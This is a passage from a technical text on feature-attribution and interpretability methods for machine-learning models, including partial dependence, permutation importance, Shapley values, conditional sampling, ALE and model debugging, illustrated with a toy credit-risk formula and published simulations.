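The averages differ by 0.10, which is the deduction in the formula. The two applicants who have actually worked for less than 10 years have a mean prediction of 0.25, and the other two have a mean of 0.0375. Simply comparing these two groups gives a difference of 0.2125, more than twice the deduction, because the groups also differ in age. Their mean ages are 30 and 52.5, and those 22.5 years, at 0.005 a year, account for the remaining 0.1125.

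Both differences are correct. An engineer checking the formula needs the 0.10 figure, while someone guessing an applicant's score from length of employment alone should expect a gap of 0.2125. The 0.10 figure relies on the impossible 25-year-old with at least 10 years of employment, but it is still accurate here because the formula makes the same deduction at every age.

The choice of starting records matters when an input's effect differs between people. In the variant of the lender's model that deducts 0.10 only for applicants aged 40 or over, the curves of the two younger applicants are flat and those of the two older ones fall by 0.10. Partial dependence falls by 0.05 if the analyst starts from all four applicants, by 0.10 if from the older two, and not at all if from the younger two. The analyst should therefore start from the records of the people the question is about. Even then, the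 average may not describe any of them, as in this example, where no applicant's prediction falls by 0.05.

### Effects hidden by averaging

A simulation by Molnar and colleagues shows how much an average can hide. They drew three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and generated the target as

Y = 3·X₁ − 6·X₂ + 12·X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. When X₃ is negative, Y falls by 6 for each unit of X₂. When it isn't, Y rises by 6 for each unit. Moving X₂ across its whole range therefore changes the expected outcome by 12 for every record, twice as much as moving X₁ does.

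They trained a random forest on 1,000 of these records and computed the curves for 200 of them. The partial dependence of X₂ was almost flat, because about half the curves rose and half fell. For X₁, all the curves rose, and the average represented them well. Someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that X₁ matters and X₂ hardly does, even though X₂ has the stronger effect on every record.

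The problem comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Unrealistic inputs aren't the cause, because the features in this simulation are independent. The remedy is to plot the individual curves beside their average. *Model Interpretation* (Dandl, Biecek and colleagues), a chapter of the manual for the mlr3 software, recommends always doing this. In its example, a model of creditworthiness, the curves for loan amount run roughly parallel, so the average is a fair summary.

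Curves that start at different heights can be hard to compare. A centred plot subtracts from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the feature's smallest observed value, according to *midr* (2025). All the curves then start at zero, and any spread comes from differences in shape. Another option is to plot the slopes. For X₂, Molnar and colleagues found that the slopes differed most near 0. The formula has slopes of −6 and 6 at every value of X₂, so this concentration near 0 must come from the fitted forest.

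None of these plots shows which feature is responsible for the interaction. In the simulation, an analyst could find it by colouring the curves according to X₃, or by plotting the average prediction for combinations of X₂ and X₃. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) also notes that a plot with many differently shaped curves is hard to read, and that the curves do not show the form of the interaction. Plotting a random sample of records keeps the lines readable but may miss a small group that responds differently.

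Differences between curves also need careful interpretation when the aim is to learn about people. In a clinical example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), some patients' curves were U-shaped while others rose or fell throughout. The paper warns that this variation may come from noise or overfitting instead of real differences between patients. The curves would still accurately describe the model, which might be giving similar patients different predictions for no good reason.

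### Permutation importance

Unlike the first two procedures, permutation importance requires the analyst to know what actually happened to each applicant, because it measures changes in the model's error rather than in its predictions.

1. Take *n* records with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. Run the model on them and compute the mean error, e₀.
2. Shuffle the values of feature *j* among the records and leave every other column alone.
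3. Run the model on the shuffled records and compute the new mean error.
4. Repeat the shuffle R times, giving errors e₁ to e_R, and average the rise:

PIⱼ = (1/R) Σ eᵣ − e₀.

One feature takes n(1 + R) calls. The original error serves for all of them, so *p* features take n(1 + pR).

Suppose the lender's 25-year-old defaulted and the other three applicants repaid. We score each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The mean error is 0.1455. If we swap the youngest and oldest applicants' years of employment, the error rises to 0.1867. If we swap the values 2 and 8, the error stays the same, because both are below the threshold. If we swap 8 and 18, it falls to 0.1430. Depending on the shuffle, the feature could seem important, irrelevant or even harmful. Over all 24 arrangements, the error rises by an average of 0.0194.

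The problem is worse with only four records, but larger data sets also need repeated shuffles. The R package iml uses five by default, and Dandl and colleagues advise using more to get useful error bars. They used 100 for their credit model. Shuffling the status of the applicant's checking account multiplied the model's classification error by about 1.18, more than shuffling any other feature did. By default, iml reports this ratio instead of the difference between the two errors. The ratio for the lender is 1.13, so "importance" is ambiguous in a report unless it is labeled as a ratio or a difference.

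Measuring changes in a model's error instead of its predictions can reverse the conclusion. In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 features unrelated to the target. The model overfitted, learning accidental patterns in its small training set. Its predictions relied on many of the features, according to marginal Shapley values. But none of the features mattered according to permutation importance on test data, because shuffling a useless feature doesn't make the predictions worse. An engineer debugging this model needs the Shapley values, which reveal that it is responding to noise, while a colleague deciding which data are worth collecting needs the permutation importance.

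### Marginal Shapley values by sampling

An exact Shapley value is an average over every order in which the features can become known. Ten features have more than 3.6 million possible orders, which is too many to average over, so people usually sample some of them.

1. Choose the record to explain, x, and a set of background records to compare it with.
2. Draw one background record and one order of the features at random.
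3. Run the model on the background record. Then replace its entries with those of x, one feature at a time in the order drawn, and run the model after each replacement.
4. Credit each feature with the change in the prediction when its own entry was replaced.
5. Repeat *m* times and average each feature's credits:

φⱼ ≈ (1/m) Σ [f(after replacing j) − f(before replacing j)].

Each repetition ends at x, so the analyst can compute the prediction for x once and reuse it. With *p* features, m repetitions therefore take mp + 1 calls to the model. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/m, so quadrupling the number of repetitions halves the typical error.

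To explain the prediction for the 25-year-old with 2 years of employment, we might first draw the 60-year-old, whose prediction is 0. Changing the age to 25 gives the impossible record from the first example and raises the prediction to 0.175. Changing the years employed to 2 then raises it to 0.275. Age therefore gets a credit of 0.175 and years employed gets 0.10. The reverse order gives the same credits because the formula has no interaction, so each background applicant needs only one line.

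| Background applicant | Credit to age | Credit to years employed |
|---|---|---|
| 25, employed 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| 35, employed 8 years | 0.05 | 0 |
| 45, employed 18 years | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60, employed 35 years | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.081 | 0.050 |

The last line matches the marginal values calculated earlier. The other lines show how much the values depend on the background. If we compare the applicant only with people under 40, age gets 0.025 and years employed gets 0. If we compare the applicant only with people over 40, age gets 0.1375 and years employed gets 0.10. The first comparison explains why the applicant scores worse than other young applicants, and the second explains why the applicant scores worse than older, established ones.

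*Explaining a simple OR function*, an official example from the SHAP package, makes the same point with a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. The model predicts that a boy will survive. His youth gets a credit of 0.14 and his sex gets −0.14 when he is compared with a background of survivors, but both get zero when he is compared with young women. The nonzero credits come from the adult women among the survivors. If we change such a woman's sex to male first, we get an adult man, whom the model predicts will die, and changing the age to the boy's then restores the prediction of survival.

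In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) criticises the common practice of choosing a background for convenience, such as a random subsample of the training data or a set of cluster centres, and argues that the question should determine the choice. This is sound advice for choosing the starting records for partial dependence too. The number of background records is a separate choice that affects the calculation's precision and speed. The developers of SHAP suggest 100 to 1,000 random records.

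### The number of model calls

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants and ten features, and the analyst uses 20 replacement values, five shuffles and 1,000 sampled orders.

| Procedure | Number of calls | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus curve for one record and one feature | K | 20 |
| Partial dependence for one feature | nK | 20,000 |
| Permutation importance for all features | n(1 + pR) | 51,000 |
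| Sampled Shapley values for one record and all features | mp + 1 | 10,001 |

Calculating the Shapley values exactly would mean evaluating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of features against every background record, or about a million calls to the model for each applicant. Each additional feature doubles that number. For models made of decision trees, the Tree SHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly. If the analyst supplies background records, its running time still grows in proportion to their number.

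### Software settings

TreeExplainer, SHAP's tool for tree models, has a setting called `feature_perturbation` that offers two ways to handle unknown features. According to SHAP's current documentation, `"interventional"` requires a background data set, from which it fills in the unknown features. This is the marginal method. `"tree_path_dependent"` needs no background data set. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that went down each.

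Version 0.47 introduced the default, `"auto"`, which selects the first method if the analyst supplies background data and the second if not. Two analysts who both keep the default can therefore use different methods. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that the interventional method was already the default for anyone who supplied background data, so little has changed for those users.

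`"tree_path_dependent"` only partly takes dependence into account, so it isn't equivalent to the conditional method. Suppose a tree has a single split, at 10 years of employment, and predicts 0.25 below it and 0.0375 above. If we know that an applicant is 25, we know which branch applies, so the exact conditional method gives age half the credit. The path-dependent algorithm gives age no credit because the tree never splits on it.

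The R package shapr estimates conditional Shapley values in several ways. Another package, xplainfi, has marginal and conditional versions of SAGE, which divides a model's overall performance among the features as Shapley values divide a prediction. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) points out that neither package provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for its conditional importances. The partial dependence functions in scikit-learn and iml are marginal. scikit-learn returns only the average unless the analyst changes the `kind` setting. For its own gradient boosting models, it also defaults to a fast method that leaves out the model's initial prediction, so an analyst who wants the curve's height as well as its shape has to set `method='brute'`.

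Another setting determines which output TreeExplainer explains. For a yes-or-no outcome predicted by XGBoost, a tree-based learner, the default is the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The choice of scale can affect the interpretation. In the lender's formula, having at least 10 years of employment lowers the predicted risk by 0.10 at every age. In log odds, the fall is 0.58 for the 25-year-old and 0.96 for the 45-year-old, so curves that are parallel in probability are not parallel in log odds. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities instead, but only with the interventional method.

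### When a curve works better than a score

The prediction for the 35-year-old applicant with 8 years of employment is 0.225, which is 0.081 above the average. The marginal Shapley values are 0.031 for age and 0.050 for years employed. The value for years employed doesn't show whether working longer would lower the prediction. A ninth year would change nothing, and a tenth would lower the prediction by 0.10.

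Now suppose another lender uses the same formula, except that the deduction starts at 15 years instead of 10. The four applicants' Shapley values are the same under both models, because the calculation uses only the values 2, 8, 18 and 35, for which the two formulas give the same results. The conditional method can't distinguish the models either, because it uses only the predictions for the four real applicants. But raising the 35-year-old's years of employment to 13 and calling each model once reveals the difference, because the first model's prediction falls to 0.125 while the second's stays at 0.225.

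*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background. It is linear if the credits for a sum of models equal the sums of the credits for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the record.

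An analyst might use the credits from such a method to decide whether a small change in a feature would alter the prediction. The theorem shows that this decision can be no better than a random guess if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. In the worst case, a rule that correctly detects 80% of real effects also raises a false alarm in at least 80% of the cases with no effect. A zero credit therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. In the lender's formula, an applicant of exactly average age, 41.25, gets zero credit for age, although every additional year lowers the prediction by 0.005. A positive credit also doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output.

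The theorem limits what an analyst can conclude from the scores without knowing more about the model. It doesn't imply that the scores mislead for every model. In a linear model, for example, dividing the marginal value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) by xᵢ − μᵢ gives the coefficient, provided xᵢ − μᵢ isn't zero. The theorem also doesn't apply when Shapley values are used only to divide the gap between a prediction and the average, which is what they are defined to do. It applies when people use that division to infer how the model behaves near the record.

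Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They report that, once the task is defined, this simple approach can outperform complex attribution methods. It can also take fewer model calls. For the lender with ten features, computing a 20-value curve for each feature of one applicant takes 200 calls, while the sampled Shapley values take 10,001.

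A score is convenient for screening hundreds of features or summarizing one decision in a few lines. A curve is more direct for examining a particular change, and the analyst can see which records produced it.

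## When unrealistic inputs mislead, and how to keep inputs realistic

When an analyst shuffles a feature that depends on others, many of the resulting records are unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's errors on them can change which features look important. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) makes the best-known case against the practice. In its example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling would test it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Both this paper and its first version, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), criticise permutation importance, partial dependence and ceteris paribus curves.

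### Ten features, two of them dependent

To have a right answer to compare with, Hooker and Mentch generated outcomes from a known formula:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise.

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the order of importance. x₁₀ comes first and x₉ second, x₁ to x₅ tie for third, and x₆ has no effect. The features are independent except for x₁ and x₂, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. The copula correlates their ranks, as in a pair of correlated normal variables, without changing either feature's own distribution.

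Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units in repeated simulations of 2,000 records each. They ranked the features by permutation importance and averaged the ranks across simulations. The order was correct for all three models when the copula correlation was 0, but only for the linear regression when it was 0.9. For the forest and the network, x₁ and x₂ then ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

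The linear result follows from algebra. For a least-squares fit, the expected rise in squared error, summed over the records, is

2β̂ⱼ² Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²,

which does not involve the correlation between features. The regression also had an advantage, because the true relationship was linear and stayed so where there were no data. On a curved relationship, a straight line could extrapolate badly too. What the simulation shows is that dependent features alone do not cause the error. Nor does a flexible model alone, since the forest and the network did well when the features were independent.

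More data only partly solves the problem. In a variation, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8 and the samples ranged from 100 to 5,000 records. The excess importance disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, some excess remained even at 5,000 records. An analyst who repeatedly discards the lowest-ranked feature could therefore keep x₁ and x₂, which are near substitutes, and discard features that contribute more.

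### Why the models go wrong

Hooker and colleagues traced the cause with only two features, again with a copula correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. The original records lie near the diagonal of the square formed by the two features, but shuffled records fill the whole square. After shuffling, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.5 in a quarter of the records, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 before.

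A decision tree predicts by averaging the training outcomes in the box where a record falls. Because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in the training data, splitting on x₂ works almost as well as splitting on x₁, and some trees split on x₂. Suppose both features of a record are 0.1 and we raise x₂ to 0.9. The correct prediction is still 0.1, because the outcome depends only on x₁. A tree that splits on x₁ groups the changed record with training records near 0.1, but a tree that splits on x₂ groups it with records near 0.9. If one tree in five splits on x₂, the forest's prediction rises to about 0.26, and x₂ appears to affect the outcome.

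This explains how a useless feature gains importance, but not why x₁ and x₂ both gained importance in the ten-feature simulation, where both have real effects. Hooker and colleagues add that when two features rise together, their effects do too. A split on either feature then captures part of the other's effect, so the trees split on the pair more often.

The neural networks erred in a different way. Hooker and colleagues fitted 100 networks to data of the same kind, and the networks' predictions varied much more in regions far from the data than in regions near it. This variation also makes shuffling look more damaging than it should. Ceteris paribus curves likewise followed the true relationship where there were data but often departed from it elsewhere.

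### The 2026 repetition

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test and calculated what each importance should be. Their standard is how much a perfect model's squared error rises when a feature's true value is replaced with a draw from its distribution conditional on the other features.

| Feature | Coefficient | True importance, correlation 0 | True importance, correlation 0.9 |
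|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.0332 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.1756 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0438 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.1067 | 0.1124 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.2400 | 0.2528 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.3750 | 0.3950 |

By this standard, x₁ and x₂ each lose four fifths of their importance and fall below x₇, because each mostly repeats what the other already tells the model. (The rise of about 5% in the other rows must come from the numerical calculation, since nothing about those features changed.)

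Borgonovo and colleagues then fitted the same three kinds of model. At a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling again overstated the importance of x₁ and x₂ for the forest. But for the network, as for the linear regression, their importance was about the same as when they were independent. The network's result differs from the earlier one, probably because the new network had learned the formula almost perfectly. Its mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it probably continued the straight lines into the empty corners. The forest explained only 85% of the variance in the outcome, against 99% for the other two models.

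The linear regression and the network are still far from the "true" 0.0332 because ordinary shuffling measures a different quantity, which would be 0.1667 for x₁ even in a perfect model, whatever the correlation. Only the forest's excess over 0.1667 comes from extrapolation. Hooker and colleagues also separate the choice of what to measure from the bias caused by extrapolation. Analysts have to make that choice even when the function is known, but the bias arises only when the function is estimated.

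The errors can be much larger in real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, where house values have a variance of about 84. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, increased the loss by about 220, compared with 0.72 when they kept the replacement values realistic. Marginal Shapley values were also implausible. For one record with an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448, and some of the predictions used to compute it were close to −1,000.

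This regression was the most accurate of their three models on test data, so a model can test well and still have this problem. The forest, which did worst in the simulation, was the least affected here. A forest averages training outcomes, so it cannot predict a value outside their range, whereas the product of two features in the regression can become very large when both have unusual values.

### Equally accurate models

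Shuffling years employed raised the mean squared error of the lender's formula by an average of 0.0194. The variant that makes the deduction only from age 40 gives all four applicants the same predictions as the formula, but its average rise was 0.0044. The whole difference comes from giving 18 or 35 years of employment to the two younger applicants, and three of those four combinations are impossible.

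The gap between 0.0194 and 0.0044 is therefore almost no evidence of how employment relates to default. But the engineer who maintains the lender's program can still use it to learn how the code behaves.

The dispute is about whether the analyst is describing the trained model or using it to estimate something else. Hooker and colleagues say they are interested in the unknown relationship behind the data, and they set aside the "model audit", their term for taking the fitted model as given and summarising its behaviour. They therefore compare permutation importance with the formula that generated the data. Their simulations show that it can misrepresent that formula, but they don't show that it misdescribes the forest, which does respond to x₂ in the empty corners. That response is useful to an analyst who needs to separate features that always move together, prepare for unfamiliar inputs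 or test a rule without exceptions.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) also treats the model as a stand-in for the process that produced the data. For this purpose, the Rashomon effect, where many equally accurate models have different explanations, creates uncertainty that can't be seen from a single fit. An analyst can estimate this uncertainty by computing a feature's importance across many models whose accuracy is close to the best. The paper also cites evidence that averaging the models' predictions and then computing importance generally works better than averaging the models' importance scores.

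Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend ordinary shuffling as a way to find useless features. They argue that if a feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide, a well-trained model should learn to ignore it as the training data grow, and shuffling it will then have no effect. Ordinary permutation importance would therefore identify the same useless features as a conditional method. But this argument is about what happens as samples grow, and the forests that responded to x₂ had only 200 training records each. It also covers only which features should score zero, not how to rank the rest. The researchers acknowledge that they know of no fully valid significance test for ordinary permutation importance.

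### Drawing realistic replacement values

An analyst whose question concerns the data can keep permutation importance but choose the replacement values more carefully. This is *conditional permutation importance*.

1. Estimate how feature *j* is distributed given the other features.
2. For each test record, draw a new value of feature *j* from that distribution, without using the outcome.
3. Run the model on the changed records and compute the rise in error.
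4. Repeat the draws and average.

The result measures how much the model's accuracy depends on information in this feature that the other features do not supply, which is narrower than what ordinary shuffling measures. Most of the methods below differ only in how they carry out the first two steps.

The simplest method divides the records into *subgroups* within which feature *j* depends little on the others, then shuffles it inside each subgroup. Christoph Molnar and others proposed using a decision tree to find the subgroups. If the lender divides its applicants at age 40, the younger two can exchange 2 and 8 years of employment, and the older two can exchange 18 and 35. No prediction changes, so years employed gets zero importance, meaning that it adds nothing to this model's predictions within each age group. But the exchange still creates a 45-year-old with 35 years of employment, who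 would have started work at 10. Narrower groups would prevent this, but they would leave fewer records to shuffle in each.

Another approach is to *shuffle residuals*. The analyst predicts feature *j* from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the records and adds them back to the predictions. The new values stay closer to the real ones but can still fall outside the possible range. For example, an applicant predicted to have 2 years of employment might receive an error of −5, which gives −3 years.

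The *Gaussian-transformed* version by Borgonovo and colleagues fixes this by keeping every new value within the observed range. It replaces each value with the normal score for its rank, shuffles the residuals of the scores, and converts the new scores back to values of the original feature. If a Gaussian copula describes the dependence among the features, the changed records follow the same distribution as the real ones. In the ten-feature test, which satisfies this condition, the method brought the estimated importance of x₁ and x₂ close to the true 0.0332 for the linear regression and the network. The forest's results varied more.

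Other data may not satisfy the condition. In the earlier example, people aged 25, 45 and 65 work 20, 40 and 20 hours a week. The average age is 45 whether someone works 20 hours or 40, so predicting age from hours gives 45 for everyone. Shuffling the residuals then has the same effect as shuffling age itself, and produces 25-year-olds who work 40 hours, a combination not found in the data.

*Knockoffs* are artificial copies of all the features, generated together without looking at the outcome. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. To measure a feature's importance, the analyst replaces the feature with its copy and records the rise in error. Knockoffs are well suited to testing whether a feature carries any information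 about the outcome beyond the others, but the swapping condition is stricter than measuring importance requires.

Borgonovo and colleagues also built a Gaussian-transformed version of knockoffs. In theory, it gives the same importance as their residual method when the copula assumption holds. For ZN in the Boston regression, however, it gave 54 and the residual method gave 0.72. Both are far below 220, but an analyst who ran only one of them would not have seen how much the result depended on the choice of method.

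*Generative sampling* learns the joint distribution of the features and draws from it. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, call their version cARFi. It starts by shuffling every column separately to make crude artificial records, and trains a random forest to tell them from the real ones. It then draws better artificial records from the leaves of the forest, trains a new forest on those, and continues until the forest does no better than guessing. At that point, the features should be roughly independent within each leaf, so the joint density is

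p(x) = Σₗ πₗ Πⱼ pₗⱼ(xⱼ),

where πₗ is the share of real records in leaf *l* and pₗⱼ is the distribution of feature *j* within it. To draw a value of one feature given others, cARFi gives more weight to the leaves that fit the known values. It needs no new training when the analyst changes which features to hold fixed.

The minimum leaf size determines how strictly the method keeps inputs realistic. With very small leaves, the new values hardly differ from the old ones, so the analyst may miss features that matter. Large leaves allow unrealistic combinations and move the result towards ordinary permutation importance. In simulations with ten correlated features and a minimum of 20 records per leaf, a test at the 5% level flagged a useless feature about 5% of the time, as it should. Larger leaves produced slightly too many false alarms.

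All these methods add a second model, which can also be wrong. Blesch and colleagues note that their significance tests ignore errors in the learned distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a partial safeguard, which they call double robustness. As the data grow, a useless feature's conditional permutation importance approaches zero if either the predictive model or the sampler is right. Double robustness doesn't ensure that other features' scores are the right size.

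### Retraining without the feature

Another way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to delete the feature's column, train a new model and compare its error with that of the original. This method, called *leave-one-covariate-out* (LOCO), measures how much accuracy the learning procedure would lose if the feature were unavailable, which helps a lender decide whether to keep paying for a data source. However, it requires training a new model for each feature, and none of these is the model that made the decisions.

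Molnar warns in his textbook that LOCO and conditional permutation importance have different interpretations because only LOCO involves retraining. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that both estimate the same property of the data. For squared error and an ideal model, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice the LOCO value, because the model loses the true value and also receives a random one in its place. This reply is convincing for someone studying the data, but Molnar's warning still applies to an engineer with one imperfect model.

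Hooker and colleagues also consider shuffling the column before retraining, which keeps the number of features the same. They found that this can make significance tests misleading. They added useless features to the data, each with a correlation of 0.7 with a useful one. When they replaced the useless group with shuffled copies, the false-positive rate of tests at the 5% level was often well above 5%. With knockoffs or draws from the true conditional distribution, the rate stayed near 5%. They therefore regard drawing conditional values *and* retraining as the best procedure, although it takes the most computation.

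On hourly records of bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under a random forest's built-in permutation importance, but low when Hooker and colleagues shuffled it and retrained the model. Results by Blesch and colleagues on the same data suggest why. Holding the season fixed drastically reduced the importance of temperature, and also holding the hour fixed reduced it further. The working-day input kept nearly all its importance, because working days can't be predicted from the weather or the time of day.

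### Features that duplicate each other

Suppose the lender's table contains both age and year of birth, and the model relies equally on both. Given the year of birth, only one age is realistic, so a conditional draw leaves age unchanged. If the lender deletes age and retrains, the new model can use year of birth instead. Both methods therefore give age zero importance, and they give year of birth zero for the same reason. A reader of the two scores might conclude that the model ignored age, even though it depends strongly on it.

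The theory that Reyero Lobo and colleagues use excludes exact duplicates, but near duplicates cause almost the same problem. In the ten-feature formula with a correlation of 0.9, x₁ and x₂ each have a conditional importance of about 0.03. Shuffling them as a pair, so that each record receives both values from the same donor, would raise a perfect model's squared error by 0.63, more than shuffling x₁₀ would. The pair is the most important input to the model, but an analyst couldn't tell this from either feature's score. The most reliable check Hooker and colleagues know of is to remove or shuffle pairs together and then retrain the model. With many features, the analyst has to decide which ones to group.

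For nearly linear models, another correction is to divide a feature's importance by how much the feature still varies once we know the other features. This recovers the feature's squared coefficient, up to a constant. But for near duplicates, both numbers are small estimates, so a small error in either can change the result greatly.

### Accumulated local effects

Ceteris paribus curves need a different remedy, because they are meant to show the shape of a relationship. Hooker and colleagues draw each curve as a solid line where the value is realistic for that record, and as a broken line elsewhere. Averaging only the solid parts would mix the effects of dependent features. In the lender's data, part of the apparent effect of long employment would be due to age.

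*Accumulated local effects*, or ALE, avoid this by averaging small changes in the prediction. The statisticians Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu defined the curve as

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f(X)/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = t ] dt,

where the integral runs from the feature's lowest value to *x*. At each value *t*, the formula takes the slope of the model, averages it over the records that have that value, and adds up the results. Models such as forests have no useful slope, so the estimate uses differences over short intervals:

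ALEⱼ(x) ≈ Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ].

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains *x*. The inner sum covers the nₖ records whose own value lies between zₖ₋₁ and zₖ.

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each record in an interval, set the feature to the upper end and then to the lower end, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
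3. Average the differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.

For years employed, we can use the intervals 2 to 8, 8 to 18 and 18 to 35. The two younger applicants belong to the first interval, the 45-year-old to the second and the 60-year-old to the third. Only the 45-year-old's predicted risk changes, and it is 0.10 lower with 18 years of employment than with 8. The curve therefore falls by 0.10, and every record used to compute it is possible. The curve also falls by 0.10 for the variant formula, whereas partial dependence gave 0.10 for one model and 0.05 for the other.

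ALE measures how the prediction changes, on average, when the feature changes slightly among people who already have about that value. The curve joins changes for different people, so it doesn't forecast what would happen to a 25-year-old over 33 years of work. Wide intervals can produce unrealistic inputs. If the lender merged the last two intervals, the calculation would require a prediction for a 45-year-old with 35 years of employment. Very narrow intervals contain few records, so their averages are noisy.

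Borgonovo and colleagues tried to turn ALE into importance scores. A score based on squared differences depended on the grid and ranked the ten features wrongly. Another score, based on squared slopes, gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅ at any correlation. It ranked the features in the order of their coefficients, as ordinary shuffling would with a perfect model, but it used only inputs close to real records.

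### Shapley values from realistic records

The sampling procedure for Shapley values can also use realistic records if the analyst draws the unknown features jointly from their distribution given the known ones. This produces the conditional Shapley values described earlier, which measure how much information each feature gives about the prediction.

Estimation is harder than for conditional permutation because each set of known features needs its own conditional distribution. Ten features have 1,022 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. A generative model such as the one in cARFi can supply all these distributions after being trained once, but any errors in the model affect every feature's score.

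Conditional Shapley values also treat dependent features differently from conditional permutation. Age and year of birth split the credit equally instead of both receiving zero, because either one is informative when we know neither. However, unused features can also receive credit. In a simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the conditional version of SAGE gave credit to a feature with no effect on the outcome, even with 10,000 records. An analyst choosing which features to measure might mistakenly discard age based on its conditional permutation importance, or keep a useless feature based on its conditional Shapley value.

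### Checking how far a test has strayed

Checking whether the changed records resemble real ones is useful with any method. A quick first check is to compare the model's predictions before and after the change. In the Boston regression, ordinary shuffling of ZN gave the distribution of predictions a long, heavy tail, which the Gaussian-transformed method largely removed. But a forest can't produce such a tail, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the records are realistic.

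The *distance to the nearest real record* does not depend on the model. The analyst divides each feature by its standard deviation, measures how far each changed record is from its nearest neighbour in the training data, and compares this with the distances between real records and their nearest neighbours. The impossible 25-year-old with 35 years of employment is 2.06 units from the nearest applicant, and the real 60-year-old is 1.79 units from the nearest other applicant. The gap is small because this distance ignores the dependence between the features, which the leverage calculated earlier takes into account. In tables with many columns, a change to one feature may also add little to the total distance, even if it makes the record impossible.

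A *classifier that tells changed records from real ones* can detect such combinations. The analyst mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means it can't tell them apart. The training procedure in cARFi stops when this happens. For the lender's four applicants, the best possible classifier would be right 87.5% of the time after ordinary shuffling and 75% after shuffling within the two age groups. The classifier's score for each record also shows which changes are most suspicious.

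An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is weak, so the analyst should confirm that it can recognise ordinary shuffling. High accuracy doesn't prove the records are impossible. A 25-year-old with 8 years of employment is plausible, but a classifier trained on the lender's tiny table would flag this applicant because no applicant in it has that combination.

*Disagreement among refitted models* indicates whether the data determine the prediction, which matters most for the interpretation. The analyst retrains the model with different random starting values or resampled records, then compares how much the predictions vary on real and on changed records. The 100 neural networks fitted by Hooker and colleagues would have failed this check in the empty corners. The refits should include models of different types, because models of one type can share the same error. The average of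 100 forests was also wrong in those corners, because every forest based its predictions there on outcomes from the nearest data.

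## Debugging: finding which inputs the model uses

The people who build a model usually have some idea of how it should behave, and debugging compares those expectations with how it actually responds. A lender, for example, expects missed payments to raise the predicted risk of default and the application number to have no effect. Debugging examines the trained function, so marginal methods suit it, and the engineer can use unrealistic inputs where they help separate one feature's effect from another's.

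### The procedure

1. Before running any tests, write down which features should affect the prediction, in which direction and roughly how strongly. List the features that should have no effect too.
2. Vary each feature alone in a range of records, and draw the ceteris paribus curves.
3. Flag every departure from the list, including expected effects that don't appear.
4. Trace each departure to the training data or the code.
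5. Repair the fault and retrain the model if necessary.
6. Repeat the same test on every feature, with the same records and replacement values.

The analyst writes the list before looking at any curves, because someone who has already seen a curve can usually think of a reason for it. Molnar and colleagues advise practitioners to state the goal of an interpretation in detail before any analysis, and say that practitioners often fail to do so.

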